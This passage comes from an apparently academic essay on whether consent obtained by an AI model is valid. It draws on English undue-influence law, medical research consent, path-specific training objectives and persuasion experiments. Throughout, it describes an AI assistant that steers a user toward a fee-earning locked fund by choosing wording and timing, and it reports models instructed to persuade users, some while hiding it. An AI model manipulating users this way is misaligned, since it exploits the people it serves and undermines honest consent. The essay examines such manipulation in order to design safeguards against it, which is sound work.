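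The last row of the table gives every self a veto, which seems to avoid choosing a judge. This approach is cautious, but that is less of a drawback for consent than for AI in general, since Mira's money stays where it is anyway without valid consent. However, the veto belongs to every self the AI *could* produce. As an assistant finds more ways to change Mira, more possible Miras can object, including some who would exist only after months of manipulation. One of them might object to a simple reminder about the boiler, and the assistant would then not be allowed to send it unless somebody ruled that her objection didn't count.

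## The view that fair procedure can replace a theory of influence

Every view so far has needed somebody to judge which influences on Mira are legitimate. Defenders of fair procedure hope to avoid that judgment, much as a parent can let one child cut a cake and the other choose first without deciding what a fair slice is. If the assistant no longer controlled what Mira read about the fund, when she read it or whom she could ask, there might be little improper influence left to judge.

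English judges have long faced a similar problem with people who sign away property to someone they trust. They have never settled on a definition of improper influence, but they have developed rules about who must prove what and who should explain the transaction to the person signing.

### How courts infer undue influence

In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided eight appeals involving wives who had offered their share of the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading opinion, wrote that influence is undue whenever the resulting consent "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will". He thought it impossible to be more precise because people gain and use influence in too many ways.

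A claimant can prove undue influence in two ways. For *actual* undue influence, she proves overt improper pressure, such as an unlawful threat. For *presumed* undue influence, she needs no evidence of what the other party said or did to get her signature. She proves that she trusted him to look after her finances, or that he had gained some other ascendancy over her, and that ordinary motives don't readily explain the transaction. The court can then infer that he abused his influence unless he produces evidence that he didn't. In an 1881 case, an impoverished father had got his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance for his mortgage debts. The judge had no direct evidence of pressure, but the father never came to court to explain himself, and the children won.

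For some relationships, including solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the law presumes that one party has influence over the other, and nobody can dispute this. The law doesn't presume that the influence was abused. Lord Nicholls pointed out that such a presumption would make every child's Christmas present to a parent suspect. A transaction needs a better explanation the more it harms the weaker party.

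Mira could probably show that she trusted the assistant with her finances, since it pays her bills. It is less clear that the transfer calls for explanation, because many people lock up savings in the hope of a better return. But few people with an old boiler would lock up more than three quarters of their savings in a fund that pays a fee to whoever suggested it.

If a court did think the transfer needed explaining, shifting the burden to the company would help Mira a great deal. She can't find out why the message came at eight in the morning, but the company can keep records of what its assistant tested and what it learned. Under the test that Appelbaum and colleagues propose, a company might benefit from not knowing this, but if it bore the burden, it would have no evidence to offer.

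The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is thin, but not what counts as abuse. Lord Nicholls said that undue influence has "a connotation of impropriety". A husband can be somewhat too hopeful about his business when he asks his wife for help without acting improperly. But if she relies on him to make their big financial decisions, he can't put his own interests ahead of hers when he decides for them both.

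### What an independent adviser has to do

The banks in these appeals had usually known nothing about how the husbands got their wives to sign. The House of Lords therefore laid down steps for a bank to take before it accepts such a guarantee. The steps apply whenever the guarantor and the debtor have a non-commercial relationship, even a happy one. They are meant to make wrongdoing less likely, and a bank doesn't have to find out whether any has occurred.

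The bank must write to the wife directly. It tells her that it wants a solicitor to confirm that she has had advice, and that this is to stop her from later disputing that she is bound. She chooses the solicitor. The bank sends him the facts about her husband's debts and the new loan, tells him if it suspects that her husband has misled her, and waits for his written confirmation.

The solicitor must meet her without her husband and explain, in plain language, that she could lose her home or go bankrupt. He discusses how much money she has, and whether she or her husband has anything else that could repay the loan. He tells her that the decision is hers alone and checks whether she wants to go ahead or would prefer him to negotiate better terms. A similar conversation with Mira would probably bring up the boiler. An adviser wouldn't need a theory of material information to ask what else she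 could live on for five years, and the question would soon lead to her likely bills.

The Court of Appeal had thought a solicitor should also satisfy himself that his client was free from improper influence, and refuse to act for her if he wasn't. Lord Nicholls rejected this as going much too far. Many wives would resent the questions, solicitors usually lack the means to find the answers, and a competent adult is entitled to make an unwise bargain. The solicitor should withdraw only in exceptional cases, where someone is obviously doing the wife a grievous wrong.

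The procedure therefore protects her understanding much better than her freedom. Lord Bingham expected it to eliminate, or virtually eliminate, the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but only to reduce the risk that he had overborne her. Lord Hobhouse called it a fallacy to confuse understanding with freedom, since the law of undue influence exists to protect people who are able to understand what they sign.

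The company behind Mira's assistant also couldn't rely on the procedure as much as a bank can. A bank may rely on the solicitor's confirmation because someone else exerted the influence. Here, the company's own product influenced Mira, and the company earns the fee. When the party that exerted the influence also benefits, proof of outside advice is only one piece of evidence, and a court may still find that the advice didn't free her from that influence.

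### Separate roles and the right to withdraw

Medical research has a similar problem when doctors recruit their own patients, who may fear that refusing will disappoint the doctor or damage their care. *Strengths and weaknesses of guideline approaches to safeguard voluntary informed consent* (Dekking, van der Graaf and van Delden, 2014) reviews eight sets of ethical guidelines and finds two remedies. One is to have someone else ask for consent. The 2013 Declaration of Helsinki, for example, requires someone "completely independent" of the relationship to seek consent from a dependent patient. The other is to change what the patient is told, for example by assuring her that she can refuse or withdraw without losing care.

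Dekking and colleagues think both remedies are valuable but not enough on their own. The research nurse who asks for consent isn't always independent, and the doctor will find out what the patient decided anyway. The patient may also find it hard to use the right to withdraw against someone they still depend on. Under their proposal, the doctor may explain a very specialised study if nobody else can do it as well, but a research nurse obtains the consent. A counsellor concerned only with the patient's interests can sit in on the discussions, and the doctor and nurse both disclose their research interests.

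This division of labour would suit Mira's case. The assistant may know more about her finances than any outsider, so it could supply the facts while somebody else asked the question. But it would still be paying her bills afterwards, and it would know whether she had refused.

The right to withdraw protects Mira only while she can still stop what she agreed to. A volunteer can leave a drug trial halfway through, although she can't undo the doses she has already taken. Because the fund locks up Mira's money, she would need either a right to change her mind before the money is transferred or a fund that allows withdrawals.

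### Taking the request away from the assistant

A regulator could combine these safeguards. The assistant may report that it is seeking permission for the transfer, but it may not ask Mira itself. An independent body that earns nothing from the fund keeps a set of truthful presentations, all of which mention the option of leaving the money where it is. It picks one at random and sends it to Mira at an hour she chose when she installed the assistant. A second source, human or AI, answers her questions and reviews her savings and likely bills. If she agrees, the transfer waits a week and then goes ahead only if she confirms.

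The invented population from earlier, whose movable half accept each presentation with probability 0.4, gives a rough idea of what each safeguard achieves.

| Rule | People who say yes | Stable share of the yeses |
|---|---|---|
| One presentation, drawn independently | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Yes to two different ones, both drawn independently | 18.0% | 55.6% |
| Yes to three different ones, all drawn independently | 13.2% | 75.8% |
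| One at a time, with up to two further draws after a refusal | 49.2% | 20.3% |
| Yes to three draws from a set that the company wrote to be persuasive | 27.2% | 36.8% |

Choosing one presentation at random stops the assistant from exploiting how much Mira's answer depends on wording, but her answer still depends on it just as much. As before, requiring a yes to several presentations filters out most people whose answers vary.

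The filter works about as well if the movable customers all say yes to the same four presentations out of ten. Requiring three yeses then leaves 11.7% of customers, and 85.7% of those customers have a stable yes. Choosing one official presentation for everyone would be a mistake in this case, because the regulator's choice would decide whether 10% or 60% of customers joined the fund.

The rule also has to limit repeated requests. An assistant that may try again after every refusal, with a new presentation each time, reaches 59.7% after ten attempts, the same result as with perfect forecasts, without any forecasting. Somebody also has to control what goes into the set. The last row of the table shows the result if the company wrote ten truthful but persuasive presentations, each of which movable customers accept with probability 0.7. Three independent draws from that set are only slightly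 better than one draw from the original.

A waiting period helps most against bad timing, because a nurse who said yes after a night shift can reconsider once she has slept. How much it helps against the influence of wording depends on who asks for confirmation at the end of the week. Suppose the assistant gets the first yes using perfect forecasts, and the independent body later asks for confirmation using a presentation drawn from all ten. If people judge the second request afresh, 30% end up in the fund, the same as if the assistant had never asked. But if half of those who would otherwise refuse to confirm stick to their first answer, 44.8% join, and only 22.3% of the yeses are stable. It is therefore safer to keep the assistant out of the first request too. Silence shouldn't count as confirmation either, because a person may have forgotten the message.

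This procedure has drawbacks. A movable customer has a 40% chance of passing one draw but only a 6.4% chance of passing three. Some of these customers would have been glad of the fund, and the rule can't distinguish them from the rest. It also excludes some people whose preference is settled, because if they misread one request in twenty, about 14% of them will fail to say yes three times running. Mira has to read more messages about something she may not find interesting, and a second source can't help with her boiler unless she lets it see her affairs. The procedure would also be absurd for small or urgent decisions. If the boiler bursts, she needs to be able to authorise a repair that afternoon.

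### No credit for a changed mind

Designers could let the assistant shape the request but remove its incentive to choose a persuasive one. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to do this for "delicate" parts of the world, where it is hard to specify how things ought to be and easy to do harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs may be an example. The method removes the agent's incentive to change those beliefs, without requiring anyone to rank them from good to bad or keep them from changing.

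In Mira's case, a small causal diagram might contain two paths from the assistant's choices to the company's profit:

- presentation → Mira's state of mind → her answer → fee → profit
- payment method → cost of the transfer → profit

An agent has an incentive to control something if a causal path runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. A path-specific objective removes the arrow from the presentation to Mira's state of mind only when calculating the reward, so the actual message still affects her. Let *a* be the presentation the assistant used and *ā* a default presentation. Ordinary training scores the assistant by U(*a*, Z*ₐ*), the profit from using *a* when her state of mind is the one *a* produces. The path-specific score is U(*a*, Z*ₐ̄*), the profit from using *a* if her state of mind were the one *ā* would have produced.

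Suppose each transfer earns the company £100 and the default is a presentation drawn at random. Under ordinary training, an assistant with perfect forecasts is credited with about £60 per customer, and one that picks at random is credited with £30. Under the path-specific objective, both are credited with £30, so the assistant gains nothing by searching for a presentation that works on Mira. It still gets credit for finding a cheaper way to transfer the money.

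Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to collect the 10 points. An agent with the path-specific objective scores its options as though the person would keep blocking the short way, so it goes the long way. But if the person is already in the river, perhaps because the agent made a random move, it takes the short way.

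If the designers count only Mira's tiredness as delicate, the assistant gains nothing by exhausting her, but it may still write at eight in the morning because her job has already exhausted her. To prevent this, they would have to treat her willingness to say yes as delicate too. Then the assistant would get no credit for clear explanations either, since these also work by changing her mind. It would have no reason to mislead or inform her. That might be acceptable if another source informed her. If the designers want the assistant itself to explain the fund well, they have to draw a diagram that separates the parts of her mind it may earn credit for changing, such as her beliefs about the five-year lock, from the parts it may not, such as her mood, and that division is a theory of legitimate influence.

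Even a well-drawn diagram doesn't guarantee a good result. In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues simulated a service that recommended ten types of article to ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the change in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive to influence people makes a system safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, which Farquhar and colleagues think is hard to prove. The first row of the table shows the corresponding result for consent, where a presentation chosen without any aim still gets twice as many presentation-dependent yeses as stable ones.

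The score also depends on what Mira would have thought after the default request, which she never received. For a single request, the company could estimate an average by sending the default to a random sample of customers. Over months of conversation, experiments alone can't identify the effect, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. A simulation accurate enough to predict Mira's state of mind would give the company much the same power over her that the procedure was supposed to remove.

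### When advice becomes a formality

The wives' lawyers in *Etridge* argued that the existing system of legal advice was a charade, and some of the facts support them. Mrs Wallace said she had spent three or four minutes at most in the office of the bank's solicitor, who showed her where to sign. In Mrs Harris's case, the bank asked her husband's solicitors to confirm that she had received independent advice. Their reply did not confirm this, and the bank took about nine months to notice. Lord Hobhouse wrote that the law had adopted a "fiction" that deprived vulnerable people of protection. He was describing earlier practice, and expected the new steps to replace the fiction with real advice.

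But the new steps still allow the husband's solicitor to advise the wife as well, as long as he sees no conflict of interest, partly because hiring another would cost more. The facts of the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025) show why this is a worry. Catherine Waller-Edwards was emotionally vulnerable when she met her partner, Mr Bishop, and he persuaded her to exchange her mortgage-free home and her savings for a house he was building. In 2013 they remortgaged that house for £384,000. According to *Economic abuse, the bank and the devil in the detail* (2025), his solicitor was also acting for her on the remortgage. A judge later found that she had agreed to the remortgage under Mr Bishop's undue influence.

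An AI adviser could give everyone separate advice at almost no cost, but a company might come to treat that advice as a formality. If the assistant gets credit for completed transfers, it has a reason to prepare Mira for the adviser's questions, perhaps by telling her a week earlier that advisers always fuss about boilers. A rule against discussing the transfer in the meantime would help, but only if someone could recognise that a remark about boilers counts as discussing it.

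The second AI could also share the first one's bias without colluding with it. If both learned from users' ratings that people like to hear that a risk is manageable, both may play down the lock. In the worst case, the second AI has the same perfect forecasts and the same preference for a yes. Only 17.3% of the yeses are then stable, which is no better than when one assistant picks both presentations, but the second opinion makes each yes look better supported.

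Separate ownership doesn't rule this out, because companies can train on similar data in similar ways. A better check would be for an inspector to remove an important fact from some requests and see how often the second AI noticed the omission. The inspector would have to know which facts are important, but could decide that in advance for a few test cases, with time for debate.

### How much judgement remains

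The test for whether a transaction calls for explanation relies on the ordinary motives of ordinary people. Judges can apply it without deciding whether the transaction was wise, but they need a view of what is normal, which can change. If assistants persuaded half the country to lock up most of their savings, Mira's transfer would look ordinary and no longer call for explanation. The test is therefore much weaker against an asker that influences millions of people in the same direction than against one that exploits a single person in an unusual way.

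A rule can avoid case-by-case judgement by naming a fact that triggers the safeguards. In the Waller-Edwards case, £39,500 of the loan was to pay off Mr Bishop's own debts. The Court of Appeal asked whether, "as a matter of fact and degree", the loan as a whole was for his purposes. The UK Supreme Court replaced this with a yes-or-no test. The lender must take the protective steps if a non-commercial joint loan, on its face, uses more than a trivial part of the money to pay off one borrower's debts. A clerk can apply that test from the application form, without knowing anything about the couple.

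The court did its moral reasoning when it chose the trigger. It chose this one because a person who takes on another person's debt for nothing in return is especially likely to be acting under undue influence. Similarly, a regulator could require an independent request whenever an AI's operator earns a fee from the transaction and the customer can't reverse it within a month. Mira's transfer would qualify, and nobody would have to decide whether the fund was good for her. The regulator would need only the modest moral premise that people deserve extra protection from an adviser who profits from a decision they can't undo.

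Decisions about content need stronger premises. Someone has to choose which presentations enter the lottery, and requiring only that they be truthful would let in too many. In path-specific training, someone has to choose the default request, which should come from a policy the designers trust. Farquhar and colleagues call deciding what is delicate "a complicated ethical decision". In each case, the people choosing have to say how an honest asker would have approached Mira. Under a fair procedure, they say this in advance and for everyone, and the company that wants her £20,000 doesn't choose.

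## The view that consent obtained by an AI should permit less

On the most cautious view, if nobody can tell whether Mira's yes was valid, the company should be allowed to do less with it. A no from her still binds the company completely. The company needs her yes before it moves her money, but it also needs something more, such as a check by someone independent, if the stakes are high, if she can't undo the transfer, or if the company profits from her agreement.

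This view has an evidential version and a moral one. On the evidential version, valid consent has its usual force, but a yes obtained by an AI is weak evidence of valid consent. If Mira later talks to an independent adviser and still wants the fund, the doubt is resolved and the limit no longer applies. On the moral version, some acts are wrong even with valid consent, so consulting an adviser would not make them permissible. The evidential version fits Mira's case better, since there is nothing wrong with locking up the savings of someone who really wants that.

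### Competence and the stakes

Medical ethics has a precedent in the sliding standard of competence, which requires a patient to be more capable when the decision is riskier. *When Consent Doesn't Work* (Hyams 2011) gives the example of a little girl who agrees to buy a small chocolate mouse at a fair price. Her consent is good enough for that, but for surgery we might also want her parents' consent. Similarly, an adult with mild dementia might be competent to accept a flu jab but not a dangerous operation, even if the operation is just as easy to explain.

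The risk also depends on which answer the patient gives. Someone with appendicitis runs a small risk by accepting surgery and may die if he refuses it, so the sliding standard requires him to be better able to make the decision if he refuses than if he accepts. Critics find this absurd, because he has to understand the same facts either way. The standard also lets a doctor question a patient's competence only when the patient disagrees.

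Another criticism is that the standard confuses how able someone is with how sure others need to be of that ability. Parking beside a Rolls-Royce takes no more skill than parking beside a skip, but the owner of the Rolls-Royce might want more proof that the driver can park. Defenders can reply that any threshold for competence is a compromise between letting people choose and protecting them from bad choices, so it may reasonably rise with the harm a bad choice would do.

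The second criticism supports the evidential version. When the sum rises from £200 to £20,000, the company may need better evidence that Mira agreed, even though she is no less competent. The asymmetry between yes and no is also less troubling in her case, because her money stays where it is if she refuses.

### How good the evidence has to be

Let *p* be the chance that a yes is valid, *L* the loss from acting on an invalid yes, and *D* the loss from disregarding a valid one. Acting on the yes is better on average if (1 − *p*)*L* < *pD*, or equivalently if *p* > *L*/(*L* + *D*).

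Suppose the assistant wants to move Mira's money to a better savings account that she can leave the next day. A mistake would do her little harm, so let *L* be 1 and *D* be 4. Her yes then needs more than a 20% chance of being valid. For the five-year fund, let *L* be 4 and *D* be 1, which raises the requirement to 80%. If only stable yeses are valid, the invented population from earlier gives these results.

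| How the company got the yes | Stable share of the yeses | Enough for the savings account? | Enough for the locked fund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant chose the presentation, with perfect forecasts | 16.8% | No | No |
| Yes to one random presentation | 33.3% | Yes | No |
| Yes to three random presentations | 75.8% | Yes | No |
| Yes to five random presentations | 95.1% | Yes | Yes |

High stakes and irreversibility raise *L*. The company's fee lowers *p*, because it gives the company a reason to search for a presentation that will get her to consent.

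Someone who thinks, as Director does, that a yes can be valid even if it depends on how the question was presented would put *p* much higher. Others would reject the calculation, because taking Mira's money without her permission wrongs her and a benefit to other customers can't make up for that. Even people who accept the calculation have to decide how bad a mistaken transfer would be for her. This is a judgement about her welfare, but a crude one that depends mostly on how much of her savings is involved and for how long.

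The limit also has to apply to the running total, or the assistant could ask for £1,000 twenty times. The company also can't treat a yes to the fund as permission for something smaller. Agreeing to lock up £20,000 for five years would not mean Mira had agreed to put £2,000 somewhere else, so the assistant would have to ask her again.

### Limits on what consent can legitimise

Hyams distinguishes procedural limits on consent, which concern the conditions in which someone gives it, from substantive limits, which concern what she agrees to. For example, a substantive limit might rule out valid consent to torture. The moral version of the view depends on substantive limits.

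Many writers defend both kinds of limit as protection against bad decisions. Hyams thinks this explains substantive limits and the sliding standard fairly well. But Hyams, like Bromwich and Millum, also thinks it matters how a person came to be ignorant, and finds that protection against bad decisions does not explain why, because a person is equally likely to decide badly whether the asker hid a fact from her or she carelessly missed it.

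Hyams proposes an explanation for why the source of someone's ignorance matters: a person who violates another's rights, or threatens to, should not gain from it, and the victim should not lose. When a violation brings about consent, the violator gains rights and the victim loses them, and treating the consent as ineffective cancels both. Suppose Harry burns Sally's newspaper, so she misses the news that house prices have crashed and buys his house at the old price. On this view, her consent is ineffective because it resulted from a violation of her right to the newspaper.

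Hyams does not require the wrongdoer to have intended or foreseen the consent, so a company would no longer benefit from not knowing what its assistant learned, as it could under Appelbaum and colleagues' test. The no-gain principle also covers gains that involve no loss to the victim. Someone who borrows an idle fishing boat without permission has to give up the fish he caught as well as the boat. By analogy, the company might have to give up its fee even if the fund does well and Mira never needs the money.

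However, all of this applies only if someone has violated a right, and Hyams does not settle which rights to information people have. He describes three positions: that people have no such rights, that they have rights only against misinformation, and that they also have a right to certain relevant facts. The assistant's silence about the boiler probably violates a right only under the third position.

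His remedy is also all or nothing. He considers an alternative in which consent at gunpoint transfers a bicycle but the gunman must then give it back. He sets this aside because it doesn't match how we think about such consent, but it looks more attractive for doubtful cases. Mira's yes could let the company transfer her money provisionally, on condition that it returns the money and its fee if she asks within a year. The company could then offer her the fund only if it was prepared to bear that cost.

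### Consent to automated decisions

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, ask what entitles anyone to hold power over people through automated decision systems, such as those that assess defendants before trial or sort school applications. They conclude that consent can at best legitimise low-risk or less consequential systems.

One of their reasons is that people often don't know a system is making a decision about them, and some would never understand how it works even with a good explanation. Their more serious reason is that people often can't avoid the system. A defendant can't pick a court that doesn't use risk scores, and a family may live too far from any school that doesn't use an algorithm for admissions. Poor people have the fewest alternatives, so they are the most likely to face such systems involuntarily. Consent may still work for small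 matters, because people can reasonably go without an unimportant service.

The argument about alternatives seems too strong for medicine. The earthquake victims in Haiti had no acceptable alternative to amputation, yet they could consent to it. The cases may differ because the surgeons hadn't caused the lack of alternatives, whereas a school that uses an algorithm could have kept a human alternative. The argument doesn't apply to Mira, since she can keep her savings account.

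Opacity is closer to Mira's problem. Stone and Mittelstadt discuss consent to a system's decisions, whereas Mira's assistant leaves the decision to her. She can understand the five-year lock without knowing anything about machine learning, but she can't take the assistant's influence on her answer into account if she doesn't know that it forecasts her replies.

For higher-stakes systems, Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation, in which everyone has equal influence over how institutions design and use those systems. A legislature could set limits on financial assistants this way. But a vote wouldn't give the company permission to move Mira's money, so it would still need her consent.

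### The charge of paternalism

A rule that prevents the company from acting on Mira's yes does not stop her from joining the fund. She can apply herself, or tell an independent adviser that she wants it. The rule may still look like an insult to her, because she is a competent adult and she agreed. On Hyams's definition, a limit is paternalistic if its justification is that it benefits people by overruling their decisions for their own sake. This rule only prevents the company from relying on an answer that its own product did much to produce.

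English law has a similar rule about wills. Someone who witnesses a will normally can't inherit under it, and few people think this treats the person making the will like a child.

The company would be more paternalistic if it acted on its own opinion of what is good for Mira. Stone and Mittelstadt imagine an investor with an excellent record whose friend spends impulsively and likes risky investments. The investor would manage the friend's money better than the friend does, but that does not entitle the investor to manage it. Similarly, doubts about Mira's yes do not give the company the right to decide for her.

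The objection is more serious if the other routes are expensive or don't exist. An adviser may charge more than a small saver could expect to gain from the fund, so the rule would keep poor customers out while rich ones could still join. Some of those poor customers would have said yes however the company asked. Defenders of the rule have to admit that it restricts these people's choices to protect others, and that a cheap independent route would make it much easier to justify.

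Refusal can also be dangerous. A patient who needs an urgent operation could die if a rule makes it harder for doctors to act on her consent. In medicine, the extra requirement should therefore be something a hospital can provide quickly, such as a proper conversation with the surgeon.

### A moratorium in medical research

Medical research is a harder case than treatment, because researchers enrol people mainly to gain knowledge. Bard (2023), in *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use*, argues that the United States should ban the use of persuasive AI to obtain consent to research until more is known about how to reduce the danger. American law mostly leaves adults to look after themselves unless someone deceives them, but research is an exception. After the public learned of the Tuskegee syphilis study, the government adopted regulations, known as the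 Common Rule, that forbid undue influence on research volunteers. Volunteers can't waive this protection, which matters because an AI persuasive enough to obtain consent to the study could probably obtain a waiver too.

The regulations require ethics committees to approve recruitment materials in advance. Bard argues this is impossible if an AI composes the material during the conversation to suit the listener. An avatar could appear to one volunteer as a prominent scientist and to another as a film star, or adopt a volunteer's way of speaking. She says no human recruiter would be allowed to do the equivalent. Drug companies have a strong motive to use such methods, because a shortage of volunteers delays profitable drugs. They are also under pressure to recruit more Black participants, and Bard notes that many experts think their low enrolment reflects a rational distrust based on experience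 of discrimination in health care.

Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting research consent*, answer calls for a ban partly by comparing AI with current practice. Ethics committees approve the information sheet and consent form but largely leave the conversation to the researcher, who may use vivid images and emotional language. The advance review that Bard wants to protect therefore covers less than she suggests. Allen and colleagues propose as a rule of thumb that AI should be no more and no less persuasive than human researchers. They add that developers could standardise how persuasive an AI is and researchers could monitor it from transcripts, neither of which is really possible with human conversations.

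This is a good reply to the claim that AI would ruin a process that now works well, but it is less convincing as a safeguard, because a transcript doesn't show why a system chose one true sentence over another. Allen and colleagues also concede that the influence would be hard to measure, since an AI might raise enrolment just by being available at all hours. There is also little expertise to draw on. *Changing patient preferences toward better trial recruitment* (2023), which deals with behaviour-change techniques in recruitment, acknowledges that neither trialists nor ethics committees are well equipped for the ethical analysis it recommends.

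There are options between a ban and parity with humans. Bard's main argument doesn't apply to a chatbot that gives only fixed answers, because a committee can read them all in advance, though such a chatbot would be less helpful to a volunteer with an unusual question. In a 2026 paper, summarised in TU Braunschweig's *Can AI keep informed consent neutral?*, Rudra and colleagues propose allowing language models but making neutrality the default and prohibiting framing aimed at recruitment. If Chwang is right that no presentation is neutral, the prohibition is more useful than the default.

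On the view that consent obtained by an AI should permit less, a volunteer's yes to an AI could permit a researcher to telephone her, or perhaps send her a harmless questionnaire. It would not permit anyone to give her an experimental drug. The AI could still explain the trial, but someone with no stake in enrolment would ask for her consent to take the drug.

### Delegating surgical consent

The case for using AI to obtain consent is stronger in surgery. In *Consent-GPT*, Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) imagine a patient, Jane, who has discussed contraception with her doctor and wants to have her fallopian tubes tied. Instead of a short talk with a junior doctor, she gets an app that explains the operation and answers her questions over the following weeks. Her doctor receives a transcript and briefly confirms her consent on the day of the operation.

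Allen and colleagues' argument depends on how badly the present system works. Hospitals often seek consent on the morning of surgery or moments before it. In one study of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% had obtained consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. In another, 73.3% of Irish surgical interns had never been supervised while obtaining consent. Allen and colleagues conclude that where delegation to junior doctors is acceptable, an app would probably be better, and that doctors might have a duty to prefer it if evidence bears this out. They do not explicitly recommend the app, and they say that research consent needs a separate analysis.

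The proposal already limits what a conversation with the app can permit. Jane decided in principle before she opened the app, and her doctor remains responsible for making sure her consent is valid. But the app would not assess whether she is acting voluntarily. Allen and colleagues say junior doctors don't normally assess this either, beyond asking whether the patient is willing to go ahead.

In their sample conversation, Jane tells the app that she isn't sure she wants the operation but doesn't want to upset her partner. The app replies that the decision should be about her, and suggests that she talk to her doctor or a counsellor. This is a good answer, perhaps better than a hurried junior doctor would give. But Jane's doctor may never learn of her doubt unless he reads the transcript carefully. A brief confirmation of her consent therefore seems too little, especially since the app itself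 tells her to consider the operation irreversible.

The hospital in this example also has no obvious reason to want Jane to say yes. A private clinic that earned a fee for each operation and trained its app on completed bookings would be much more like Mira's company.

### What the studies measured

In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) tested what the British public thinks of such an app. In November 2024 they asked people to read about Robin, who needs gallbladder surgery, and analysed 376 responses. Everyone read the same GPT-4-generated consent conversation, but the researchers told each participant that Robin was talking to either the surgeon, a junior doctor or the app. Participants then rated whether the consent was meaningful, sufficient and proper, and whether they would be satisfied in Robin's place.

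| Who talked to Robin | Agreed that the consent was valid | Would be satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 97.6% | 96.8% |
| Junior doctor | 96.2% | 93.1% |
| Consent-GPT | 87.6% | 59.5% |

Many people evidently thought a process they wouldn't like could still produce valid consent. The human and AI versions also differed in timing, which probably raised the app's ratings. Robin could use the app for two weeks but had only ten minutes with either doctor, on the morning of the operation. In all three versions the surgeon also checked the consent documents, so the ratings don't apply to consent that an AI handles alone.

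Perceived validity is not the same as validity. Stone and Mittelstadt make a similar point about power, and note that Enron had a good reputation until its misconduct came out. The study also provides little evidence about voluntariness, because the story begins with the statement that Robin wishes to have the operation, and none of the questions were about whether Robin had decided freely.

Real patients have used AI in several trials. Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, published a systematic review of 33 studies in September 2026. They had searched the literature in February 2025, so their results are history as far as current models are concerned. They describe three randomised trials of AI in consent conversations:

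- **Coronary angiography**, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries: patients who could put questions to GPT-3 understood the risks significantly better than patients whose physicians led the process. The two groups were about equally satisfied.
- **Vasectomy:** some patients talked to GPT-4 before their appointment. Clinicians rated these patients' understanding at 8.8 on average, against 6.7 for the others, and their consultations took 7.7 minutes instead of 10.6.
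- **Knee replacement:** patients who used ChatGPT scored 10.5 on an anxiety scale after giving consent, against 12.8 for the others. They were also more satisfied with the information they got before surgery.

The reviewers had some concerns about bias in all three, mainly because patients and staff can't be blind to whether an AI is involved. This is a particular problem in the vasectomy trial, which measured understanding by the clinician's impression.

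The angiography result is the best evidence here that an AI can help with the information condition. Satisfaction is much weaker evidence, since people may be satisfied with a conversation that left out something important. Lower anxiety is ambiguous. A patient may be calmer because she understands the operation or because the AI made the operation's risks sound smaller.

Another study in the review suggests that the second possibility is realistic. Researchers compared GPT-3.5's leaflets on four common pain medicines with the British Pain Society's. Raters found them equally accurate, but the AI's leaflets were more positive in tone. A patient could understand every fact in such a leaflet, like it, and agree to the treatment because of its tone.

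Dababneh and colleagues' review allowed for studies of patients' autonomy in making decisions, but they report no measurement of voluntariness from any of the three trials. In their review and the vignette study, the evidence that AI can improve consent concerns what patients understand, how they feel about the process, and what the public thinks of it.

Interviews like those of Appelbaum and colleagues would miss any influence that patients didn't notice. A trial could instead give every patient the same AI for the same length of time and randomly vary only how it presents the truth. Any difference in how many patients agreed would then have to come from the presentation, not from easier access. A hospital could use the result to see how much its patients' consent depends on presentation, but it would still have to decide how much dependence it could accept before an irreversible operation.

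## How far AI systems move people's choices, and whether people notice

The figures for Mira's assistant came from an invented population, in which half of people would accept some truthful presentations of a request and refuse others. How closely real people resemble this population matters to every view of valid consent. A few warnings might protect Mira if people usually notice when an AI is steering them and can resist, but if they don't notice, she can't resist the assistant's influence or complain about it. Researchers have tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people, mostly with small sums of money or political opinions at stake.

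### Steering a choice

In the experiment most like Mira's case, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026) had 2,012 American readers choose an e-book that they expected to receive. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model either listed sponsored books first or had instructions to persuade people to pick them.

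| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI that tried to persuade and hid it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the search page and the simple listing had little effect on choices. The instruction to persuade had a large effect, which labels did not reliably reduce.

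The models rarely invented facts outright. The techniques most closely associated with success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly, much as Mira's assistant might describe her current savings account in half a sentence. But the models also embellished the sponsored books, so the experiment doesn't show what effect truthful presentation could have alone.

Hiding the persuasion made it weaker, which suggests that an AI may have to give up some influence to avoid suspicion. Even when hidden, the persuasion still produced nearly twice the search page's rate, and only 14.6% of the participants exposed to it reported any bias.

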